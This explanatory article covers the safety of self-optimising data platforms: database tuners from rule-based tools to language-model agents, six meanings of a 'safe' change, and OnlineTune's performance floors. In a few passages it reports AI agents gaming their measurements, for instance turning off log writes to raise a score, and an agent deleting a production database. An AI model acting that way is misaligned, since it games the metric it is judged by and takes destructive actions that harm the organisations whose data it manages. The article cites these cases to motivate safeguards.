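# Safety of autonomous self-optimising data platforms: what "safe" means for systems that change their own configuration

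## Data platforms that tune themselves

A data platform consists of the databases, warehouses, pipelines and storage that hold and process an organisation's data, together with their settings. The databases record events such as sales, payments and changes of address as they happen. Warehouses are databases for analysing long periods of history, and pipelines are programs that move data between systems and reshape it on the way. A self-optimising platform also contains software that changes the platform's own configuration, usually to speed up queries or reduce costs. It does this in production, on the live systems that users and businesses depend on.

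A tuner is any program that proposes or applies such changes. Some tuners are a few lines of arithmetic inside the database, and others learn from measurements. The newest, called agents, use a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to choose commands, and then run them.

### What a tuner can change

The most familiar target of self-tuning is the knob, a configurable setting such as the size of a database's cache, which keeps copies of recently used data in memory to avoid slow reads from disk. Other knobs control how often the database writes to disk, how many users can connect at once and how much memory a single sort can use. Changes to many knobs take effect immediately, but some require a restart.

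An index is an extra data structure that lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. It takes up storage and slows down writing, because the database has to keep the index consistent with the table. Indexes are natural to automate in relational databases, which store data in tables, because, as *Self-Tuning Database Systems* (Chaudhuri and Narasayya, 2007) explains, adding or removing an index changes how fast a query runs but not its answer.

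The database also needs a plan for every query, which sets which tables to read first, which indexes to use and how to join the results. The query optimiser picks the plan by using statistics about the data to estimate how much work each alternative would take. A tuner can therefore change plans without changing any queries, by refreshing the statistics or adjusting a setting in the formula for those estimates. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has such a setting for the assumed work of fetching data from a random position on disk. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering it on machines with solid-state disks made a write-heavy workload run 1.4 times faster but reduced a read-heavy workload's throughput by 24%.

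When a data platform slows down or fills up, engineers may have to make changes outside the database engine. Agarwal, Amini and colleagues at IBM (2025), in *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*, list changes to servers, storage and networks, splitting up workloads, and reworking schemas, which define the tables and columns. They expect agents to take on this work and to enforce access policies, which determine who may read or alter which data. Unlike changes to indexes, these changes can affect more than speed. A query written for the old schema may fail under the new one, and a wrong access right can expose data.

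### Why operators automate the work

PostgreSQL has more than 300 configuration settings, known as knobs. Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine Learning*, found that over 15 years of releases the number of knobs roughly tripled in PostgreSQL and grew almost sixfold in MySQL, another open-source database. The default settings are little help. MySQL's defaults in 2016, for example, were set for a machine with 160 MB of memory.

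The knobs are also hard to set, even one at a time. In one experiment by Van Aken and colleagues, MySQL's response times improved as they enlarged the cache from 10 MB to 1.5 GB. Past that point, the machine ran out of physical memory and performance got worse. The right cache size also depended on a second knob, the size of the log file, because a large cache with a small log forced the database to write to disk more often. Lin and colleagues tested all 55 pairs among 11 influential PostgreSQL knobs and found a sizeable interaction in 33 of them. They ran each combination only once, so the exact count is uncertain, but their finding agrees with the MySQL result.

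The best configuration also depends on the workload, the stream of queries and updates that a platform receives, including its mix, volume and timing. Van Aken and colleagues found the best configuration for each of three workloads, then ran every workload under all three. Each workload's best configuration was the worst for another. One switch cut response times by 90% on the workload it suited and raised them by 3,500% on a different one. Rules of thumb can therefore fail on some workloads. A common one gives a quarter of the machine's memory to PostgreSQL's cache. When Lin and colleagues applied the official guidelines, which include this rule, 7 of the 22 queries in a standard analytical test slowed down by more than 10%. The larger cache had taken memory that the operating system was using to hold temporary files, so large sorts spilled onto disk.

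A good administrator could work out most of the configuration for one database and one workload, but there aren't enough administrators to keep doing it for all of them. Van Aken and colleagues cite estimates that staff account for almost half the total cost of owning a large database system and that many administrators spend nearly a quarter of their time on tuning. Pipelines have the same problem. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data warehouse, reports that failures in its internal pipelines rose because it had more pipelines, while the team looking after them did not grow as fast.

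### The control loop

IBM made this shortage the basis of a research programme in 2001. Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, introduced "autonomic computing" in a keynote at Harvard that March. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. IBM's manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, followed in October. It argued that complexity was the industry's main obstacle and that, if growth continued at the same rate, there would soon be too few skilled people to keep the world's computers running. It also acknowledged that engineers would have to build more complicated computers to make them simpler to run.

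The engineering version came two years later. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described a "managed element", which could be a disk, a database or a whole service, paired with an "autonomic manager" that controls it. The manager works in a loop of four steps around a shared store of knowledge:

1. Monitor: collect measurements from the managed element and its surroundings.
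2. Analyse: work out from them whether something is wrong or could be better.
3. Plan: choose a change that should help.
4. Execute: make the change, after which monitoring picks up its effects and the loop starts again.

For a database, the measurements might be query times and reads from disk, the analysis might find that the cache is too small, and the plan might be a new value for one knob. People stay outside the loop and set its goals. In Kephart and Chess's scheme, administrators write policies that state the result they want, and the manager decides how to achieve it. They used databases to show why self-managing systems were needed, noting that Oracle and DB2 might have hundreds of parameters that few people knew how to tune. They also warned that tuning one large subsystem can have unexpected effects on everything connected to it.

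IBM soon put part of the loop into its DB2 database. A tutorial from IBM (2004) describes a Health Center that monitored the database from installation, alerted the administrator when a measurement crossed a threshold, suggested remedies and could start corrective action on request.

### Three generations of tuner

The first database tuners are older than IBM's programme, but the loop describes both them and their successors. With some tuners, a person carries out the last step. Tuners have changed over time in where their analysis and plan come from.

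First-generation tools based their choices on human-written rules and the database's own statistics. TDWI's *Using Machine Learning for Automatic Database Tuning* (2021) describes how early knob tuners put facts such as the number of processor cores and the amount of memory into a formula to get basic settings for a few knobs. The first index tools were expert systems with their own rules about which indexes would help. They fell behind as databases began to use indexes in cleverer ways, because nobody could keep an external model of the query optimiser accurate.

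Microsoft's AutoAdmin project, which began in 1996, got round this by using the database's own optimiser. The tool enters a hypothetical index in the database's catalogue, samples the data to produce statistics for it, and has the optimiser estimate the resources a query would use if the index existed. This "what-if" estimate doesn't require building the index. The project led to the Index Tuning Wizard, which shipped with SQL Server 7.0 in 1998. According to Chaudhuri and Narasayya, who worked on it, no commercial database had offered such a tool before. IBM followed in 1999 and Oracle later.

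Second-generation tuners learn from trials. OtterTune, built by Van Aken and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, first records the database's performance and internal counters, such as pages read from disk, for a set period. It compares these with records of earlier tuning sessions to find the most similar past workload. It then fits a statistical model to the combined data to predict how the knobs affect performance, picks a promising configuration, installs it and measures again. The administrator stops the process when the gains are good enough. In tests on three databases, OtterTune's configurations cut response times by 58–94% compared with the default settings or those from other tuning tools, and it came close to human experts' results in under an hour.

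Researchers then varied the objective and the method. *Centrum* (2025) includes in its overview ResTune, which reduces the resources a database uses while still meeting its service agreements. OnlineTune, from *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (2022), searches for better settings while trying to keep performance above a minimum level.

The third generation uses language models, at first only to read documentation. GPTuner, for instance, uses a model to extract each knob's meaning and permitted range from manuals and forum advice, then passes these to a conventional search. Lin and colleagues object that this search can only be as good as the manuals. Their tool, PerfEvolve, gives an agent a procedure instead of recommended values. The agent measures which knobs matter for the workload, finds out which ones interact, and tunes those together.

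*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full operator. In each round, a language model reads the workload, current settings and runtime counters, identifies the likely bottleneck, and proposes changes to the database's knobs or the operating system's parameters. Other components check the proposal, apply it, confirm that it took effect, and repair or roll back a failure. These safeguards exist because a single bad value can do a lot of damage. An oversized cache can exhaust the machine's memory, and PostgreSQL will not start under certain pairs of settings that are each valid separately. On standard benchmarks, AgenticDB beat the best competing tuner by 118% on average.

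Benchmarks are tidier than real workloads, though, and the evidence from real ones is more mixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, compared language models with the Index Tuning Wizard's successor, partly on customers' own workloads. In several cases the models found indexes that made queries run much faster than the older tool's choices did. The quality of their recommendations also varied widely. (Chaudhuri and Narasayya are among the co-authors, so the comparison comes partly from the people who built the older approach.)

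### Recommending and applying

Kephart and Chess expected automation to arrive in stages. Software would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and finally act on minor decisions as people came to trust it. Databases didn't follow that order neatly. SQL Server 7.0 introduced advice and automatic action in the same release. Its Index Tuning Wizard only recommended indexes, and an administrator had to decide when to run it, supply a representative workload, read the result and create the indexes. But the server automatically generated missing statistics whenever a query needed them. Today Microsoft's Azure SQL Database can create and drop indexes without a person issuing the command.

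Agents also differ in whether they apply changes themselves or only propose them, and the label "autonomous" does not settle which. Snowflake has an agent that investigates failed pipelines, tests a repair and submits it for review, on average within 16 minutes of the failure, but a person decides whether the repair goes live. In *Finding performance wins in our own traces with a coding agent*, an engineer at Sentry describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent could test queries only on a read-only copy of the database and submitted its changes as drafts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DBAgent*, call their system for Huawei's cloud warehouse an autonomous agent that diagnoses and remediates incidents in production, but by their account its reasoning engine generates remediation recommendations. Formal scales of autonomy put a boundary at about this point. Luo, Li and colleagues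 (2026), in *Data Agents*, separate assistants that suggest settings from agents with direct access to the database that adjust settings themselves.

A tuner can also apply changes while producing a recommendation. OtterTune recommends a configuration after installing a series of trial configurations, restarting the database when a knob requires it. It needs administrator privileges to do this, unless the operator sets up a second copy of the database for the trials. It also needs a hand-maintained list of knobs it must not change, because some knobs can cause the database to lose data and OtterTune cannot detect which ones. An index adviser that relies on what-if estimates does not run such trials.

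### The orders database

An invented example helps compare the kinds of change. An online shop keeps its orders in a database on a machine with 16 GB of memory, 4 GB of it allocated to the cache. Customers place orders all day, staff look them up, and the finance department runs reports. After monitoring the platform for a month, the shop's tuner proposes four changes.

The first is to enlarge the cache from 4 GB to 12 GB. More of the orders table would fit in memory, so lookups that now wait for the disk would return sooner. The remaining 4 GB would have to serve the operating system, every open connection and every sort. On a busy day that may be too little, and the database could slow down sharply or crash.

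The tuner also proposes a new index on customer and order date. To show customers their past orders, the database currently reads through much of the table. With the index, it could go straight to the right rows. The index would take up disk space and add a little work to every new order. Building it would compete with live traffic for a while, and the query optimiser might start using it for queries that run better without it.

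Third, the tuner proposes dropping an index on the tax region of each order because no query used it during the month. That would free storage and make each new order slightly faster to record. But finance runs a tax report once a quarter, and the last run was six weeks ago. Without the index, the next run would have to read the entire table, which would slow the report and perhaps the shop's customers too.

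The last proposal is to delete a storage volume, a virtual disk that the shop rents from its cloud provider. No machine has read from it or written to it all month, and deleting it would lower the monthly bill. The volume may be left over from a forgotten test, or it may hold the only copy of the orders that the shop archived when it last changed servers.

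## What counts as a safe change

Whether the shop should allow any of these four changes depends on what it means by "safe". Database researchers mostly mean that performance does not drop. *Automatic Configuration Tuning on Cloud Database* (2024), a survey of the field, describes safety mainly as avoiding configurations that could make the system slower. That definition is little help with the storage volume, since deleting it would slow nothing down. In practice "safe" can mean at least six things:

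1. Performance floor: performance never falls below a baseline.
2. Probable floor: performance stays above the baseline with a stated probability.
3. Good average: performance over a long period is close to the best achievable, whatever happens on the way.
4. Invariants: certain conditions hold at every moment, such as "no committed record is lost".
5. Reversibility: the operator can undo every change.
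6. Bounded damage: no single change can do more than a set amount of harm.

A change can satisfy any one of these and fail another.

### Floors under performance

*Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, the paper that introduced OnlineTune, defines the performance floor precisely. Let f_t be the database's performance during step t, with higher values better. The step is safe if f_t ≥ τ, where τ is the safety threshold. The authors set τ to the performance of the default configuration, because cloud providers have to meet their service agreements under that configuration. τ changes with the workload, so the tuner needs an estimate of how the default configuration would perform on the current workload. The authors assume one is available, for instance from a model trained on past measurements.

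Tuners that don't enforce a minimum level of performance often fall below it. In tests on MySQL, 50–70% of the configurations that two earlier learned tuners tried were worse than the default. The database also hung twice because its memory settings added up to more memory than the machine had.

But a tuner can keep performance above the floor τ and still do serious harm. Databases normally write a log record of each transaction to disk before confirming it, so that a crash cannot erase the transaction. Pavlo, Butrovich and colleagues point out in *External vs. Internal* that turning this off makes the database faster but may lose data in a failure.

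A strict floor is also hard to guarantee, because the performance of an untried configuration is uncertain. OnlineTune applies a configuration only if a pessimistic estimate of its performance exceeds τ, but that estimate holds only with high probability, so performance can still fall below the floor.

A small risk per step adds up quickly. OnlineTune acts every three minutes by default, which makes 480 steps a day. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of breaking the floor:

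- Expected violations per day: 480 × 0.01 = 4.8
- Chance of at least one violation in a day: 1 − 0.99^480 ≈ 99%

To bring the chance of any violation in a day down to 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 48,000.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a model that mispredicts the workload at 9:00 will probably mispredict it again at 9:03. The expected number of violations is still 4.8 a day, but they cluster. In the extreme case, all 480 steps break the floor on one day in a hundred and none do on the other 99, so the chance of a day with any violation is only 1%.

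An operator therefore has to ask whether a stated probability covers one step or a whole period. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write a safety constraint for programs that learn by trial and error. One caps the expected number of unsafe steps, and another caps the probability of any unsafe step in the period. The probability can never exceed the expected number, so capping the expected number at 0.01 also caps the probability at 1%. Capping the probability at 1% does not limit the expected number to 0.01, which is 4.8 in the extreme case above. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of walking and flying robots, likewise finds that meeting a suitable cap on accumulated cost guarantees the probability limit but is not equivalent to it.

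Counting violations also ignores their size. A step slightly below τ and a step in which the database hangs each count as one violation.

### Good on average

In *DBA bandits*, Perera, Oetomo and colleagues (2020) built an index tuner that creates real indexes, times the queries and learns which indexes are worth having. They treat the task as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which the tuner must divide its trials between untried indexes and the best ones found so far. They say their method has a "safety guarantee on worst-case performance".

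This guarantee limits the tuner's regret, which is the total gap between the benefit it obtained and the benefit it could have obtained with full knowledge. Finding the best set of indexes would take too long, so Perera and colleagues compare the tuner with a fixed fraction of the best benefit, about 63% for a standard greedy search. They prove that regret over n rounds grows no faster than about √n, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero like 1/√n.

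A bound on total regret still allows single disastrous rounds. Suppose the total after n rounds is at most √n minutes. After 10,000 rounds that is at most 100 minutes, or 0.6 seconds per round on average, but all 100 minutes could fall in one round. Bad rounds could also continue forever, though less and less often. A tuner that lost a minute in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing in between, would stay within the bound. The OnlineTune paper objects to the bandit's guarantee on the grounds that mission-critical systems need every step to be safe, which a √n bound doesn't ensure.

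In the experiments, running times jumped after the first round for both the bandit and the competing commercial tool, as they chose and built their indexes. Over whole tests the bandit was usually faster, by 11–75% on randomly ordered workloads. A company that runs reports overnight can reasonably care about the total time, but a shop may lose the customers who arrive during the jump.

### What the operator measures

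The same change can pass or fail depending on what the operator measures. In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, on a film database, the queries took 24 seconds longer in total with the commercial tool's indexes than with no added indexes. An operator watching only the total could have mistaken this difference, about 3.5%, for noise. But one query that had taken less than a second took 7–8 seconds in some runs, because the optimiser picked a poor plan that used the new indexes.

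The mean response time can improve while some requests become much slower. Suppose 100 order lookups take 20 milliseconds each, and after a change 98 of them take 10 milliseconds and two take 400. The mean falls from 20 to 17.8 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% now take 20 times as long. The change therefore passes a performance floor set on the mean but fails one set on the slowest 1%.

On a shared platform, a change that improves average performance may leave some customers worse off overall. Lin and colleagues found a PostgreSQL configuration that raised performance by 35.2% on a read-heavy workload but lowered it by 4.3% on a write-heavy one and by up to 18.6% on an analytical one. If a provider applied it to three customers, one with each workload, performance would rise by about 4% on average, but two of the three customers would be worse off.

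The baseline matters as much as the measure. On changing workloads, OnlineTune beat MySQL's own defaults by 54–94%, but it beat experienced administrators' settings by only 16–22%. With τ at MySQL's defaults, a tuner could throw away everything the administrators had gained without a single recorded violation. (The experiments used the administrators' settings as the threshold.)

A human administrator might notice that a metric is improving for the wrong reason, but when an agent does the tuning, it is safer to assume that nobody will. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that tune the software for running language models, keeps all measurement out of the agent's reach because an agent "optimizes whatever the measurement layer rewards".

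### Invariants

Some conditions should hold no matter how much faster a change would make the system. Durability, the guarantee that committed data survives a crash, is usually one of them. Pavlo and colleagues warn that an agent will turn off log writes if it discovers that doing so improves its score. The agent cannot work out the right setting from measurements, because the setting depends on how much data the organisation decides it is willing to lose. OtterTune therefore needs its list of knobs that it is forbidden to change.

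Correct results, access rights and legal limits are invariants too. *Agentic Data Environments*, by Ang, Huang and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that picks deductible business expenses out of credit card receipts. Its query might run without error and still reveal one person's receipts, record a purchase that nobody made, or deduct the full price of a steak dinner when US tax law allows half.

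Invariants that exist only in people's heads, or in an application that the agent bypasses, offer little protection. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) asked two language models to write updates for a database with six rules that its schema did not enforce, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt left out the rules, none of the 60 updates checked any of them. When the prompt listed them, 40 of the 60 updates did nothing if the change would break a rule, and reported no error. Another 15 raised an error, but a plain check of this kind can fail when two updates run at the same time. Four had no check at all. Kalumin and Deshpande conclude that the database should hold the rules and enforce them on every writer.

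A platform can keep every invariant and still be useless. For example, a database that has stopped responding loses no committed records and leaks no secrets. The slow query on the film database is a milder case, in which the user got the right answer but several seconds late.

### Reversibility and bounded damage

A tuner that learns by trial will make mistakes, so it matters whether the operator can undo them. Wachi and colleagues note that conventional learning algorithms are built on the assumption that any state can be reached from any other, which fails in practice when an action is catastrophic. One method they describe avoids this assumption by requiring that the program always be able to return to its initial safe state. Changes to knobs often meet this condition because the tuner can save the old value. For other changes, the best remedy may be compensation, a new action that offsets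 the harm.

A reversible change can still break the performance floor, because restoring a setting does not undo what happened while the change was in effect. If the 12 GB cache crashes the shop's database at noon, the tuner can go back to 4 GB within minutes, but some customers will already have bought elsewhere.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" to mean bounded damage. It scores an agent as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. A low frequency of violations can still offset their severity under this formula. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks, though many operators would accept only the first agent.

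Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures could hide a serious risk. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well overall. They treat safety as a hard constraint, as older engineering fields do. The US aviation regulator's target, for example, is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

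Near a capacity limit, even a small change can slow a system sharply, so allowing only small changes, for instance by letting a setting move no more than 10% at a time, doesn't bound the damage. In *Database research, frontier AI, and idiot savants, oh my!*, a developer of the RavenDB database describes a test in which 50 clients wrote to a cloud disk. Adding three more pushed the load just past the disk's limit, and response times rose from under 2 milliseconds to over 250.

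Small losses can also accumulate. If each change can reduce throughput by up to 2%, 35 bad changes in a row could halve it, and a tuner acting every three minutes could make them in under two hours. Restricting each change to one customer's database protects the other customers, but that customer could still lose all their data, which would break an invariant even though the damage was bounded.

### The six meanings applied to the orders database

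The table shows how each meaning of "safe" applies to the shop's four proposals, assuming that the database keeps writing its log to disk before confirming an order.

| Meaning of "safe" | Enlarge the cache to 12 GB | Add the customer and date index | Drop the tax-region index | Delete the storage volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance floor | Fails if memory runs out on a busy day | Fails if the build slows live traffic or any query gets a worse plan | Holds until the quarterly tax report | Holds if no machine needs the volume |
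| Probable floor | Depends on how often such days occur; one month is little evidence | Plausible, if tests cover the main queries | Holds on most days, fails almost surely on report day | Likely to hold |
| Good average | Likely to hold if busy days are rare | Likely to hold | Likely to hold: one slow report against a quarter of faster orders | Holds, and costs fall |
| Invariants | Hold if the database recovers properly from a crash | Hold | Hold: the report is slow but correct | Fail if the volume has the only copy of the old orders |
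| Reversibility | The setting is reversible; lost sales are not | Yes, by dropping the index | Yes, by rebuilding it, which takes time | No, unless the shop has a backup |
| Bounded damage | No: a crash stops the whole shop | Largely, with limits on disk space and build time | Largely: slow service until the report ends or the index is back | No: the whole archive could go |

The new index is probably the change the shop has least reason to fear. It could easily slow some query for a while, but the worst likely outcome is a period of slow service that ends when someone drops the index. A tuner that assessed only performance and cost would still rate the index as the riskiest change, and would delete the volume first.

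### Worst cases and the cost of caution

Ang and colleagues argue that worst cases decide whether people adopt automation at all. They define its value as benefits minus costs. The benefits build up gradually over many successes, while the costs arrive suddenly and can be hard to reverse, as when an agent deletes a production database. People also don't base their trust on average performance, and a single conspicuous failure can put them off out of proportion to its likelihood. On this view, better average reliability won't persuade users while a catastrophe remains plausible, so "best-effort" safety is not enough.

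Their evidence for how people react is indirect, drawn from a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation and the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, which found that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Neither paper measured whether companies adopt database tuners. People's reactions could also be mistaken, in which case the answer might be to explain the averages better.

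A stronger reason to look at worst cases, and one that does not depend on psychology, is that a good record cannot rule out rare disasters. After 1,000 independent changes without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which at 480 changes a day means more than one failure daily. The shop can tolerate that while it gathers more evidence if a failure means a slow query, but if it means losing the archive, the shop needs a limit on the damage before the tuner starts.

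However, a rule that forbids every violation can also prevent improvements. On a real workload, a database tuned by OnlineTune processed 39.4% more transactions than it did under the administrators' settings. During tuning, OnlineTune applied several configurations that fell below the floor, all within 10% of the baseline. An operator who allowed no violations would have had to give up both those trials and the gain.

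Safeguards can also block safe work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared three guards for cases where a system's state changes between an agent's decision and its action. The tests covered 16 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. The first guard blocked the action if anything had changed, the second if the affected record had changed, and the third only if the conditions that made the action safe no longer held. None of them let through an unsafe write under the conditions the test had declared, but when the change was harmless, they blocked 100%, 80% and 0% of actions respectively. Across all these trials, which used scripted actions rather than an agent's own choices, 29.0% ended in safe completion under the first guard and 74.4% under the third. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that were not covered by the third guard's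 list of conditions, and it failed to block any of them.

Tight restrictions can also leave faults unrepaired. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) found that agents got stuck more because they lacked access than because they reasoned badly. They could not query the production database to find which statement was holding a lock, and they could not use a test copy instead because the deadlocks (transactions stuck waiting for each other) appeared only under production load. The paper recommends giving agents an audited, read-only view of locks, activity and query plans, without database credentials. An agent could then find the fault but not change anything, so someone else would have to make the repair.

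## Searching for better settings above a performance floor

A tuner that learns from trials has to run some settings before it knows how well they perform. On a live database, every trial affects real users, so an operator who wants a performance floor needs a way to judge settings before trying them. OnlineTune, from Alibaba and Peking University, brought such a method to databases in 2022. Its developers believe it was the first tuner to adjust a live database with safety in mind. *Centrum* classifies earlier tuners by contribution and lists only OnlineTune under safety assessment.

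Earlier learned tuners mostly ran their trials on a copy of the database. That kept their many bad trials away from customers, but it didn't help when the workload changed. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, which introduced OnlineTune, took the best settings that two earlier tuners had found for a fixed workload and applied them as the mix of transactions gradually shifted. The settings performed better than the default at first, but worse after 75 minutes.

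### How OnlineTune picks a setting

At each step, OnlineTune tries to solve this problem:

maximise f(θ, c) subject to f(θ, c) ≥ τ

Here θ is a configuration, meaning a value for every knob the tuner controls. The context, c, is a numerical description of the current workload and data, including how fast queries arrive, their types and how many rows the query optimiser expects them to read. The operator chooses the performance measure f, such as transactions per second, and τ is the safety threshold. The problem is difficult because the tuner can observe f only by running θ.

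The search needs at least one configuration that is known to be safe, because otherwise the first trial would be a guess. OnlineTune starts from the default configuration. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted performance μ for any configuration and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty of that prediction. The model assumes that similar configurations perform similarly in similar contexts, so σ is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.

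OnlineTune combines the two numbers into a pessimistic estimate, the lower bound μ − βσ, where β sets the degree of caution. It accepts a configuration only if this bound is above τ. Suppose the shop's database handles 1,000 transactions a second under its current settings, so τ = 1,000, and the model predicts 1,050 with a slightly larger cache:

| Prediction μ | Uncertainty σ | β | Lower bound | Decision |
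|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 40 | 2 | 970 | Reject |
| 1,050 | 20 | 2 | 1,010 | Accept |
| 1,050 | 20 | 3 | 990 | Reject |

If the model's errors follow the assumed bell curve, performance has an 11% chance of falling below the floor when σ is 40 and a 0.6% chance when σ is 20. The tuner can reduce σ by first testing settings closer to those it has already tried.

A Gaussian process becomes unreliable when it has to cover dozens of knobs over their full ranges. OnlineTune therefore considers only a small region around the best configuration found so far. The region initially extends 5% of each knob's range, then doubles after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures. If the shop's cache could be any size up to 16 GB, the first candidates would lie within 0.8 GB of the current 4 GB, and the tuner could reach 12 GB only through a series of successful steps. When progress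 stalls, the tuner instead searches along a line through the best configuration, which helps it escape a local optimum.

Next, veto rules remove candidates that an experienced administrator would reject. Most of these rules come from MysqlTuner, an open-source script that suggests settings for MySQL. One rule rejects settings that would let the database's buffers add up to more than the machine's physical memory, the mistake that twice hung the database under earlier tuners.

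OnlineTune usually picks the remaining candidate with the highest optimistic estimate, μ + βσ. Occasionally it picks the most uncertain candidate at the edge of the safe set to test whether the set can grow. It runs the chosen settings for three minutes, measures performance and updates the model. If performance fell below the floor, the estimated safe set shrinks and the tuner goes back to settings close to the best known configuration.

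### What the experiments found

OnlineTune's tests ran on MySQL 5.7, on a cloud machine with 8 virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. It controlled 40 knobs, all of which can be changed without a restart. The main tests used three standard workloads (order processing, a Twitter-like service and analytical queries with many joins) and kept changing the mix of queries. Each test lasted 400 intervals of three minutes, or 20 hours. τ was set to the performance under experienced administrators' settings.

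The offline tuners, designed to run on copies, fell below the floor in 22.2–97.8% of the 400 intervals, or between 89 and 391 of them. OnlineTune reduced the number of unsafe settings by 91.0–99.5%, leaving at most about 35 in a test. The offline tuners also caused several system failures, while OnlineTune caused none.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of competitors. Most of these tuners had no reason to avoid bad trials, because a bad trial on a copy only wastes time. One of them, ResTune, was given the same floor as OnlineTune, but it still has to try unsafe settings to learn where the floor lies.

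OnlineTune's own violations tended to occur close together. In a further test, the workload switched between order processing and analytical queries every 100 intervals. Soon after the first switch to analytical queries, several of OnlineTune's settings produced response times slightly over the limit. It adapted faster when the analytical queries returned, because it could reuse the model from the earlier analytical period.

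The OnlineTune evaluation also removed the safeguards one at a time. Removing the lower bound led to far more unsafe choices than removing the veto rules, which cover only a few of the ways a configuration can be slow. OnlineTune also made more unsafe choices when it could search the whole range of every knob at once.

Restricting the search slowed it in some cases. On a fixed order-processing workload, OnlineTune took 176 trials to get within 10% of the best known performance, while an ordinary optimiser with no floor took 74. OnlineTune's best setting improved performance by 17.0%, and the ordinary optimiser's by 20.0%. On the analytical workload, OnlineTune's gain was larger (11.7% against 7.8%), so a restricted search doesn't always find worse settings.

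### How much the lower bound guarantees

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015 for optimising an unknown function without trying unsafe inputs. SafeOpt has a proven guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays above the lower bound for every input at every step. With δ = 0.01, the chance of any violation in the whole run is at most 1%, however many steps it takes.

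The proof requires β to come from a formula. Its inputs are the data so far, the amount of noise in the measurements, and a smoothness bound, a number that limits how sharply the function can vary. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that all the implementations they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4. This voids the guarantee. To see whether it matters in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with each of three choices of β:

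| How they set β | Runs that broke the floor, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the formula, with the true smoothness bound | 0 |
| From the formula, with a smoothness bound that was too low | 1,338 |

The simulated function had only one input and well-behaved noise, so these rates do not carry over to databases. But a database with 40 knobs and a changing workload is probably no easier.

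There is no established way to work out the smoothness bound for a real system. If the bound is too high, the tuner becomes so cautious that the search can stall, and if it is too low, the tuner may try unsafe settings. *PACSBO* (2024) proposes estimating the bound from data during the search. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt and related algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on this bound.

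OnlineTune takes its β from a 2010 study by Srinivas and colleagues. The OnlineTune paper states only that the bounds hold with "a high probability", without giving the probability or proving a guarantee for the whole system. The evidence for OnlineTune's safety is therefore mainly experimental.

Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the smoothness bound with the largest possible measurement error, E, and the steepest possible slope, L, which engineers are more likely to know. If the tuner has measured performance y at one setting, another setting at distance d is safe when y − E − L × d ≥ τ. Suppose the shop measures 1,100 transactions a second, with an error of at most 20, and knows that throughput never changes by more than 50 for each gigabyte of cache. With τ = 1,000, the tuner can move the cache by up to (1,100 − 20 − 1,000) / 50 = 1.6 GB. The guarantee is certain as long as both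 limits are correct.

A limit on slope, meaning how sharply performance can change between nearby settings, is hard to apply to databases. A small increase in the cache can exhaust memory and take a database from normal service to a hang. If the limit were steep enough to allow for such a drop, the tuner could hardly change the settings at all.

### Assumptions that a live database can break

Some knobs violate the assumption that similar settings perform similarly. One MySQL knob limits how many threads can work inside the storage engine at once. A value of 1 allows one thread, but 0 means no limit. The Gaussian process treats 0 and 1 as similar settings, so good performance at 0 leads it to predict good performance at 1. In a test of OnlineTune without its veto rules, knobs like this caused most of the unsafe choices. The full system has a rule that blocks low thread limits, but someone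 had to know about the problem to write that rule. *TUNA* (2025), a study of tuning on cloud machines, found that some configurations also make software behave unstably, typically by changing which parts of the code run.

The floor is uncertain too, because the tuner has to estimate it again for each workload. Suppose the shop's current settings could handle 1,100 transactions a second on today's workload, but the tuner still sets τ at 1,000. A new setting that delivers 1,050 would pass the check and make the shop slower.

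Cloud hardware makes a baseline harder to measure. *TUNA* sampled more than 43,500 virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud over 68 weeks and found that their performance still varied significantly. Longer measurements help, as OnlineTune made more unsafe choices with five-second intervals than with one-minute intervals because performance varied a lot over five seconds even when the configuration stayed the same.

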